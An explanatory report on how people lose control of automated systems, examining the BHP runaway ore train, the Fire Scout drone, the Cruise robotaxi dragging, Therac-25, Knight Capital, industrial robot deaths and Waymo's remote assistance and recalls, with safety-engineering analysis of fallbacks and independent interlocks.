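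The automatic train protection system had detected the movement and requested braking, but it could do so only through the electronic brakes, which were already on in some cars and could not be applied in the rest. It had no valve of its own to empty the brake pipe. The controllers set a signal to red, which made the system request braking again, but the train passed the signal at about 80 km/h. The vigilance control was inactive because the driver, in securing the train before leaving it, had applied the locomotive brakes and put the direction lever in neutral.

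The controllers told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move to a safe place. The runaway reached 162 km/h on a line where loaded trains are limited to 60 km/h, giving it more than seven times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. It slowed on a climb, sped up again, and passed one of the stopped trains at about 130 km/h. At 05:20 the controllers set the points at Turner South to derail the train by making it cross to the other track too fast to stay on the rails. It arrived about six minutes later at 144 km/h, 91 km from where it had started to roll. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and about 2 km of track, but injured nobody.

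By the three questions used for the 737 MAX, the driver had control for the first hour, because moving one handle would have secured the train. After about 04:40, nobody could stop the train without wrecking it, but the controllers could still choose where it crashed.

It is less clear whether BHP could fairly expect the driver to know about the handle. The procedure included the step, but the ATSB found that BHP had not clearly explained why it mattered and relied heavily on drivers' memories. The driver was on a sixth consecutive night shift and was probably tired, although the ATSB did not conclude that fatigue contributed.

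BHP had known of the danger for 19 months. In March 2017, after a similar failure, another driver had left a loaded train nearby with its air pipe full, but that train did not run away. The next day BHP's maintenance staff reproduced the fault and saw the brakes release, and the brake supplier confirmed the 60-minute limit. BHP changed its operating instruction in April, but did not add the fault to its risk assessment or check whether the new instruction worked.

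The electronic brakes had stopped the ore train and held it as designed, but they released after an hour. The Shadow drone's procedure also has a one-hour limit, after which the drone comes down by parachute. A time limit can be a reasonable way to save batteries, but designers need to check what state the vehicle will be in when the limit expires. On the ore train, it would have been safer to empty the air pipe automatically before the control units shut down, or to let the protection system do it.

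BHP instead made drivers complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab, and it explained in the instruction why the emergency position matters. This is better than relying on memory, but a person still has to carry out the step.

### The Fire Scout, 2010

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter with a maximum weight of 3,150 lb (1,430 kg), during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that this happened about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should then have followed its lost-link routine, the actions an unmanned aircraft performs by itself when it stops receiving commands.

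AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* reports that a Navy commander told the New York Times the routine was supposed to return the Fire Scout immediately to the airfield to land. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* describes the programmed response only as landing. Instead, the aircraft flew about 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest at 2,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

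The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station and landed the helicopter at Webster Field, part of the naval base. This took about 30 minutes, IEEE Spectrum reported, and the authorities nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that the aircraft had been about 40 miles from Washington. Flying directly there at its average speed over those 30 minutes, it would have reached the city in less than an hour. There were no reported conflicts with other aircraft.

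The Navy blamed a software fault combined with a user's action, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The Navy said it had found the fault on this flight, which implies that earlier tests had missed it. It is not clear whether testers had ever cut the link after the same user action.

A lost-link routine is hard to test because it runs only when the link fails, so its faults have fewer chances to show up than those in software that runs on every flight. The routine may pass a test in which engineers cut the link soon after take-off, yet fail an hour later because of something an operator has entered in the meantime. Testers would need to cut the link at different stages of flight and after different commands, including mistaken ones. Similarly, a driverless car's fallback manoeuvre may work on a dry test track but not in the rain or with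 the failed sensor that made it necessary.

The second ground station worked because it did not depend on the faulty routine. Judged by the three questions, the operators had an effective command and used it before anyone was hurt. But they needed half an hour, too long to keep the aircraft out of restricted airspace, so they had lost control over that outcome.

Other people, such as air traffic controllers, also need to know what an aircraft will do when its link fails. In NASA research on contingency procedures, Fern and colleagues found that lost-link routines varied considerably between aircraft and missions, and that US operators agreed each one separately with the aviation regulator. They cite the Fire Scout as an aircraft that did not do what its crew expected. An air traffic controller can clear the route of a drone that flies home predictably, as the controllers in Western Australia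 did for a train, but can do much less about a drone on an unknown course.

### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

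Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. But the taxi misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact. Its software was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop.

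Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors identified in Exponent's report. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. As with the trains in Washington, the taxi then followed its rules correctly using false information.

Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and driverless cars that stopped in the road have blocked traffic. But the Cruise taxi had already stopped when it began to pull over, and any further movement put the woman underneath it in more danger. The design assumed the outer lane was the safe state, which was true only if nobody was under or beside the car.

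A driverless car that wrongly stays in its lane on a city street causes a delay and some risk of a rear-end collision, but one that wrongly moves can kill someone. After any collision with a person, or with something it can't identify, the car should therefore stay where it is until it has positive evidence that the space underneath and around it is clear. This is harder to justify on a fast motorway, where a lorry may hit the stopped car before help arrives.

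*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven cars, argues that a manoeuvre the vehicle performs without analysing its surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a manoeuvre may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other. The Cruise taxi did analyse its surroundings but reached the wrong conclusion, so a car also needs a way to check its conclusions before it acts.

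A remote employee could hardly have prevented the dragging. Even at a walking pace of 5 km/h, the car would have covered 20 feet in less than five seconds, and the employee would have had to understand the situation and send a stop command in that time. This was a loss of control because, once the car began to move, nobody could send a command that would take effect soon enough.

These findings come from reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024), who had testified for the plaintiff in the Oklahoma trial over Toyota's software, based his own analysis on them and notes that the public version of Exponent's report is redacted. Cruise had reasons to play down what happened. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and said this was partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Exponent's main finding is still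 credible because Exponent blamed Cruise's own software.

### What the rules require of a fallback

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two regulations have the same technical requirements. Countries write the first, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own law. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

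Under the new UN rules, a system that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before handing over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This name is more accurate than "minimal risk condition", since stopping in a traffic lane may reduce the risk without minimizing it.

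The rules state when a car must reach that condition, but not how to get there or where to stop. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be at a standstill with the parking brake on, and possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

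This flexibility is reasonable because no single stopping place is safe on every road. But it means the quality of a fallback depends heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service than on pass/fail tests.

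The drafts also set a general standard that a system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, Connected Automated Driving reported. This is a stronger test of the Cruise taxi than any definition of a safe state, because the car was stable and stopped both before and after it dragged the woman. A careful driver who had just run over somebody would not drive on without finding out where that person was.

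Reporting rules may miss some unsafe stops. In a proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the text required companies to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached that condition in an unsafe place or had conflicts with other traffic on the way. A stop just past a blind bend could therefore go unreported. Regulators who want to learn which fallbacks are dangerous would need reports of those stops too.

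Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the safety group ETSC have also proposed that a car should fall back to a mitigated risk condition, rather than begin switching its system off, when the person does not have enough time to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The reasoning is the same as in Bainbridge's rule that a failure too fast for a person to handle needs an automatic response.

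The manoeuvre itself has a separate standard, ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), for cars at Levels 3 to 5. It describes two basic types, a stop in the traffic lane and a stop on the shoulder, and covers how a system chooses between them and when it may change from one to the other. It does not cover how the system detects that it needs to stop, so a car could follow the standard exactly and still perform the manoeuvre because it misjudged a collision, as the Cruise taxi did.

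Regulators and engineers have paid less attention to what happens after the stop. The paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that planning often ends with the manoeuvre, although someone still has to decide what to do if the vehicle has stopped somewhere unsafe. It suggests that a remote operator may not need to decide at once if the car is on a hard shoulder. The car can rejoin traffic when the original problem is gone and it is safe to do so. Otherwise it might continue at reduced capability or move a short distance to a better place. The system needs to check that nobody is in the way before the car moves again.

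## Stopping industrial machines and trading software

Most factory machines have a simpler safe state than a car or an aircraft. They can stop where they are and lose power without endangering anyone, as long as a brake holds any raised arm or heavy load. Engineers can therefore leave the stopping to an independent safety layer, a device that does not rely on the machine's own controller. It only has to detect one dangerous condition, such as an open gate, and cut the power.

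Safety checks should be separate from the controller they monitor because a fault in the controller may also disable any checks it runs on itself, as the plaintiffs' experts argued in the Oklahoma trial over Toyota's software. The BHP ore train had a similar weakness, since its protection system could brake the train only through the electronic brakes.

### Guards, locks and emergency stops

The simplest safety layer is a fence. Murashov and colleagues at NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, point out that most industrial robots cannot sense their surroundings. Such a robot swings its arm through the same space whether or not someone is standing there, so factories put robots in cages, usually with an interlocked gate that cuts power to the motors when someone opens it.

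Maintenance workers have to go inside the cage, so they need a different safeguard, called lockout. A worker switches off the machine's power supply, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key. If several people are working on the machine, each adds a lock, and nobody can restart it until they have all come out. Before going in, the worker also tries the start button to check that they locked the right switch.

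An emergency stop depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) lists the hazards of a mobile robot and recommends an emergency stop button in case the robot cannot stop during use. The button works only if it cuts the power through its own circuit, because one that sends a stop request to the controller will probably fail if the controller does.

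When a process moves too fast for a person to react, engineers fit a safety system with its own sensors. A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams across the opening of a press, and the press stops when a hand interrupts one. In a chemical plant, a second pressure sensor may shut off a heater when the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the main controller is doing.

### How much a safety layer adds

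The benefit of a safety layer can be estimated with a short formula:

hazard frequency = rate of dangerous demands × chance that the layer fails on demand

A demand is an occasion when a protective layer has to act. Suppose the controller of a heated tank lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A separate pressure switch turns off the heater, but fails on one demand in 100. The tank would overpressurise 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. A company with 200 such tanks would still expect an accident about every five years.

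The one-in-100 figure depends heavily on testing, because a broken safety switch can go unnoticed until someone needs it. If a switch breaks once in 50 years on average and the plant tests it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the switch is out of order about 1% of the time. With a test every ten years, it is out of order roughly 10% of the time.

A second switch seems to improve matters enormously. If the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10,000, and the tank overpressurises once in 100,000 years. But both switches may be on the same pipe, which can clog, or the same technician may have set both wrongly. Suppose that a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each switch's failures. The chance that both fail is then

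0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108

The first number is the chance of a shared-cause failure and the second is the chance of two separate failures. The tank now overpressurises about once in 9,300 years, so a modest overlap in the causes of failure removes more than nine-tenths of the second switch's benefit.

Sharing a part with the controller is worse. Suppose one sensor feeds both the controller and a single safety switch, and that sensor causes half of the dangerous demands by sticking at a low reading. The switch will fail on every one of those demands. The accident rate is then (0.05 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.01) per year, or about one accident every 20 years instead of every 1,000. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had the same weakness.

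### What happened when robots killed people

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, was working at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a one-ton robot fetched parts from storage racks. The robot was running slowly, so he reportedly climbed into the rack to get the parts by hand (Guinness World Records, *First human killed by a robot*). Its arm hit him in the head and killed him. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million (Computer History Museum, *What Happened on January 25th*). The family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

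Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the US census of workplace deaths and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 34, the robot was fixed in place. In 32, a robot moving under its own power struck or caught the victim, and in at least 24 somebody was maintaining the robot at the time. Where the records described the maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

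These tasks are dangerous because a stopped robot may restart when it receives a signal. In one case Layne describes, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them. In another, an injection moulding machine began its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. A third worker was hit by a robotic platform after something accidentally tripped a light sensor. All three machines still had power, and lockout would have prevented the movement.

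The total of 41 is uncertain. The census has no code for robots, so Layne searched the accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and believes this probably missed some deaths. NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, as Business Insurance reported in *Robot safety works both ways*. The counts probably differ because there is no agreed definition separating robots from other automatic machinery.

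None of these counts measures how many robots departed from their program. Layne's figure of 32 covers robots that moved under their own power, including those carrying out their normal cycle. In the cases he describes, the robot appears to have made an ordinary movement that the worker did not expect. Other cases may have involved a faulty controller, but the number is unknown, so 32 is not a count of robots that ran out of control.

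Injury records have the same gap, though they cover newer machines. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, mainly causing finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and most often caused leg fractures.

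The largest set of US claims comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 937 involved fixed robots and 64 mobile ones. One worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and the wheel ran over his hand. But nearly a third of the claims came from overexertion or from falls, slips and trips, and 202 involved an unpowered robot. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped.

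The Ohio study has no separate category for humanlike robots. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and such robots by type. The most common type, with 18 events, is a robot falling onto a person, and another 15 events are blows from an arm or torso. These figures do not give an accident rate, but they point to a problem with emergency stops. Cutting the power makes a bolted-down arm safe if its brakes hold, but it may make a two-legged robot fall.

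### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so most of what is known comes from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, which Leveson and Turner (1993) collected in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

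The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. For electrons it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays it used a beam about 100 times stronger, which hit a target to produce the X-rays. A filter then absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The main danger was that the strong beam would switch on while the turntable was in the wrong position, with no target or filter in the way.

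The previous model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits that monitored the beam and with mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose not to duplicate all of these devices, so the same software set up the beam and did many of the safety checks. One person had written that software over several years, using some routines from the older machines.

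The Therac-25's software contained a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which task gets to shared data first. One task handled the operator's typing while others prepared the machine, and they exchanged information through shared memory that one could change while another was using it. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds. If the operator corrected an entry within that time, one task could act on the correction while another kept using the old value.

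In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted "e" for electrons, corrected it, and pressed return quickly to move through the other fields, as she had learned to do with practice. The screen confirmed the settings and showed that the beam was ready. But the turntable was in position for electrons while the beam was still at X-ray strength.

When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. The dose display showed 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

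Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads prescribed. The patient died of complications five months later. The display had probably shown an underdose because the radiation exceeded what the machine's dose sensors could measure, and the software gave no warning when that happened.

### Why nobody believed the reports

In June 1985, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could run without spreading, and its engineers answered three days later that it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small position switch and changed it. In February 1986, it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, by letter that an overdose there was impossible and that no other incidents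 had occurred.

Two AECL engineers visited Tyler after the March accident and tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical fault, but an engineering firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and it overdosed a second patient four days later. AECL found the software problem only after this second accident, and much of the evidence came from Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist. The problem occurred only when an operator corrected an entry quickly, so longer testing without that step could not have revealed it.

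Operators had also learned to ignore the machine's warnings. Leveson's *Medical Devices* cites a therapist at another clinic who reported an average of 40 low-dose faults on some days. The messages were mostly numbers that the manual did not explain, and operators could resume treatment with a single key up to five times before the machine required a reset. The Tyler operator had also been told in training that the many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

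AECL's confidence rested partly on a 1983 safety analysis. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million, without justification, and explicitly excluded software errors. Even if that were the chance per treatment, eleven machines each giving 50 treatments a day, 250 days a year, would average one wrong selection in about 1,800 years. Six overdoses occurred in about 20 months. The estimate may have been correct for hardware faults, but the safety checks were part of the same program whose errors they were meant to catch.

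The Therac-20 had related software faults, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injury, so nobody discovered the faults until after the Therac-25 accidents. This is unusually good evidence for the value of a safety layer independent of the software. Canada's radiation protection agency had asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks in November 1985, four months before the first Tyler accident. AECL added hardware safeguards in the 1987 redesign.

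Better programming would not have fully replaced a hardware interlock. Leveson and Turner note that these accidents were unusual in involving coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from software that correctly carries out incomplete requirements. A switch that blocks the beam when the turntable is out of place protects against both kinds of error. Interlocks can also cause harm, as the landing at Warsaw showed, but a missed radiation treatment is usually much less harmful than an overdose, so on this machine it made sense to stop the beam whenever there was doubt.

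### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without an automatic stop

Operators can fail to stop trading software because they do not know what to stop, even though software has no momentum and should be easier to stop than a robot. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

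Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter tracked how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold and stopped it when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If Power Peg ran again, an order for 1,000 shares could set off an endless series of 100-share purchases.

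In July 2012 Knight's programmers prepared its order router, SMARS, for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. They replaced the old Power Peg code and reused the flag that had once activated it. A flag is a yes-or-no setting in an order that determines which code handles the order. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

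From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them, as with the alarms at the Washington Metro.

When trading started, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS. The technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers also run the old code whenever an order carried the flag.

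This was a reasonable first guess, since undoing the latest change often fixes a new problem. But the new code was correct, and the staff had left the old code and the flag in place. They could have disconnected the router while they diagnosed the problem. That would have lost them some business, but every minute they left it connected added to the losses.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

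Several simple limits could have stopped this. Comparing the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered would have revealed the error within seconds. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Its main risk monitor displayed positions only after the trades, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly trace them because the account combined positions from several sources. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

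Knight had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In 2013 the company agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of direct access to markets.

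A false alarm from an automatic limit at a broker of Knight's size would interrupt trading for many customers, and a limit low enough to catch every error would also block some large but legitimate orders. But a limit that compares completed trades with customers' orders is unlikely to trigger by mistake, since a router should not buy far more than the customer requested. Even after trading stops, the firm still holds the shares it has bought and can go on losing money on them.

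### Who had lost control

The three questions used for the 737 MAX give different answers for different people in these cases.

| Case | Party | Effective command | Known and in time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot restarts during maintenance | Worker | Lockout before entering | Yes, if the employer had taught and enforced it; not once the arm moves | Surprise that becomes a loss of control |
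| Robot restarts during maintenance | Employer | Guards, training, lockout rules | Yes, usually long before | Avoidable mistake |
| Therac-25, Tyler | Operator | Not pressing the key to continue | No, because the screen showed an underdose | Loss of control |
| Therac-25, Tyler | AECL | Hardware interlocks; warning other clinics | Yes, after the earlier reports | Avoidable mistake |
| Knight Capital | Knight | Disconnecting the router | Yes, within the 45 minutes | Surprise, badly handled |
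| Knight Capital | Other traders | None over Knight's router | No | No control to lose |

The Tyler operator could not have interrupted the first overdose, which lasted less than a second. She could have prevented the second by not pressing a key, but the dose on the screen and everything she had learned about the machine suggested that continuing was correct.

Knight is judged more harshly because its staff could see something was wrong and had a command that would have stopped it. The SEC faulted the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. But the judgement depends on which part of the loss is considered. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute. If they grew evenly, a team that recognised the problem and disconnected the router in five minutes would still have cost the firm about $50 million. Only an automatic limit could have prevented most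 of that loss, and during those first minutes Knight had lost control of its trading.

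## Supervising driverless fleets from a distance

Knight Capital could have stopped its losses by disconnecting one order router, but a company that shut down thousands of driverless taxis at once would block roads wherever the cars happened to be. With nobody at the wheel to take over, the company keeps control mainly through the software it installs and its decisions about where the fleet may drive. It also employs people who answer queries the cars send from the road, which the industry calls remote assistance.

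Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the leading American driverless fleet. It offers rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and says it provides more than half a million trips a week. Most of the public record therefore concerns Waymo, and that record is a poor guide to how other companies' cars compare.

### What the car decides and what a helper may answer

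A Level 4 car does all of the driving, including deciding to stop when something goes wrong. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and may give it a new goal or tell it to fall back to a safe state. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants. According to the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, they have no joystick and supply context and suggestions while the software keeps driving.

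On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote helper in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The helper could not have prevented the collision, just as nobody at Cruise could have stopped its taxi from dragging a woman in 2023.

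How many cars one helper can look after depends on how often the cars need help and how long each answer takes:

helpers busy = cars × questions per car per hour × hours per answer

If 3,000 driverless cars each send two questions an hour to remote helpers, and each answer takes 30 seconds, an average of 3,000 × 2 × (30 ÷ 3,600) = 50 helpers are busy, or one for every 60 cars. Now suppose that a power failure turns off the traffic lights in one city, and 500 cars there each send a question once a minute. Those cars alone need 250 helpers. A company that staffs for an ordinary hour has far too few, and the cars wait in the road for answers.

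The figures are invented, but such outages happen. In December 2025, Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists that shutdown among the software's struggles. The calculation shows why adding staff would help little in such an event. Software that could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without human help would do more, because it would keep the number of requests low.

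California requires companies to describe remote assistance in the safety case for their driverless cars. They must cover what triggers a request, how long responses take, the average and longest communication delays, what the helper can see and how helpers are trained. They do not have to include the number of cars per helper. Leaving it out is defensible, because the same ratio may be ample on a quiet night and inadequate in a power cut, but a regulator would then need response times from the worst hours as well as the average ones. A US Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote helpers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

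### One program in every car

A driver who misunderstands the law on school buses is a danger on the roads they use, but the same error in a fleet's software affects every car in the fleet at once.

Suppose a fault appears once every 500,000 miles. A person who drives 12,500 miles a year would encounter it about once in 40 years. A fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would encounter it four times a week. Each event can look like an isolated mistake to those who see it, although they all have the same cause.

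In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry based on one media report. On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta had approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the extended stop arm while children were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. By December, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

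Shared software also makes correction quicker, because a company can send one update to every car, while a government has to reach human drivers one by one to change their habits. Waymo carries out its recalls through software updates, without workshop visits. It filed one related to school buses in December 2025, covering 3,067 cars, and one related to freeway construction zones in June 2026, covering 3,871. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions another, for more than 3,000 cars, after some had driven into standing water.

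An update is only as good as the company's understanding of the fault, however, and an incomplete correction also reaches every car.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a month after the school bus recall, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs the events from video. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane beside the Waymo, and a remote assistant in Novi answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind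 it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The first of the three questions used for the 737 MAX is whether an effective command existed, and one did. The car was already standing still, and a "Yes" would presumably have kept it there. The helper could also be expected to know the answer, since they were asked about the one fact that mattered and the lights and arms were working. The NTSB has not reported what the helper's screen showed, and this part of the judgement would change if the picture hid the signals. There was also enough time, because a stationary car with no passengers could wait. On the evidence so far, this was a human mistake inside the operator's own organisation, and Waymo had not lost control of the car.

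The design made the mistake more dangerous than necessary. A wrong "No" sent a car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would have caused only a short delay. A company could therefore require more evidence for an answer that sets the car moving than for one that keeps it still. A second helper would catch a slip of the finger, but two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same error. It would be better to hold the car until its sensors no longer detect a stop arm or flashing lights.

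Koopman, the safety researcher who testified against Toyota, concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully solved the problem. The 12 January case is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the car did stop and a human helper gave the wrong answer. But the Austin school district reported another passing on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March. Each would have to be reconstructed separately to show whether the software or a helper was at fault.

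Much of the evidence in such cases comes from outside the car. The bus in Austin carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. California requires driverless cars to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but this requirement does not apply when a car passes a bus without a collision.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news item that quotes the company's recall filing. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he was riding with his fiancée that month when their car drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He remembered telling her, "We're dead." The car eventually left the freeway for a residential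 neighbourhood.

Waymo suspended its freeway rides. According to the recall filing, the software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might enter one because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first is a false estimate of the situation, like the track wrongly judged vacant in Washington. The second is a badly chosen rule, closer to the braking logic at Warsaw. An update that improved cone recognition would not fix a rule that ranked closed lanes below other dangers.

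The cars began returning to freeways in late July with new software. On 5 November, three of them entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

Who had lost control there depends on whether the question is about one car or the fleet. A remote assistant can tell a car to fall back to a safe state, but if the software did not recognise the closure, nothing would have triggered a request for help, and the assistant would not have known that anything was wrong. At 65 mph (105 km/h) a car covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds, so even an assistant alerted immediately might have been too late to keep it out of the closure. For the individual cars, this was probably a loss of control, although nobody has published the messages between the cars and the company for that night.

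Waymo had an effective fleet-wide command, which was to keep its cars off freeways. It had used that command in May, knew why it might need to again, and had more than three months to do so after the cars returned. Whether returning them was a mistake depends on how well Waymo had tested the new software, and there is little public evidence on that. But the three cars on Route 101 show that the testing missed something.

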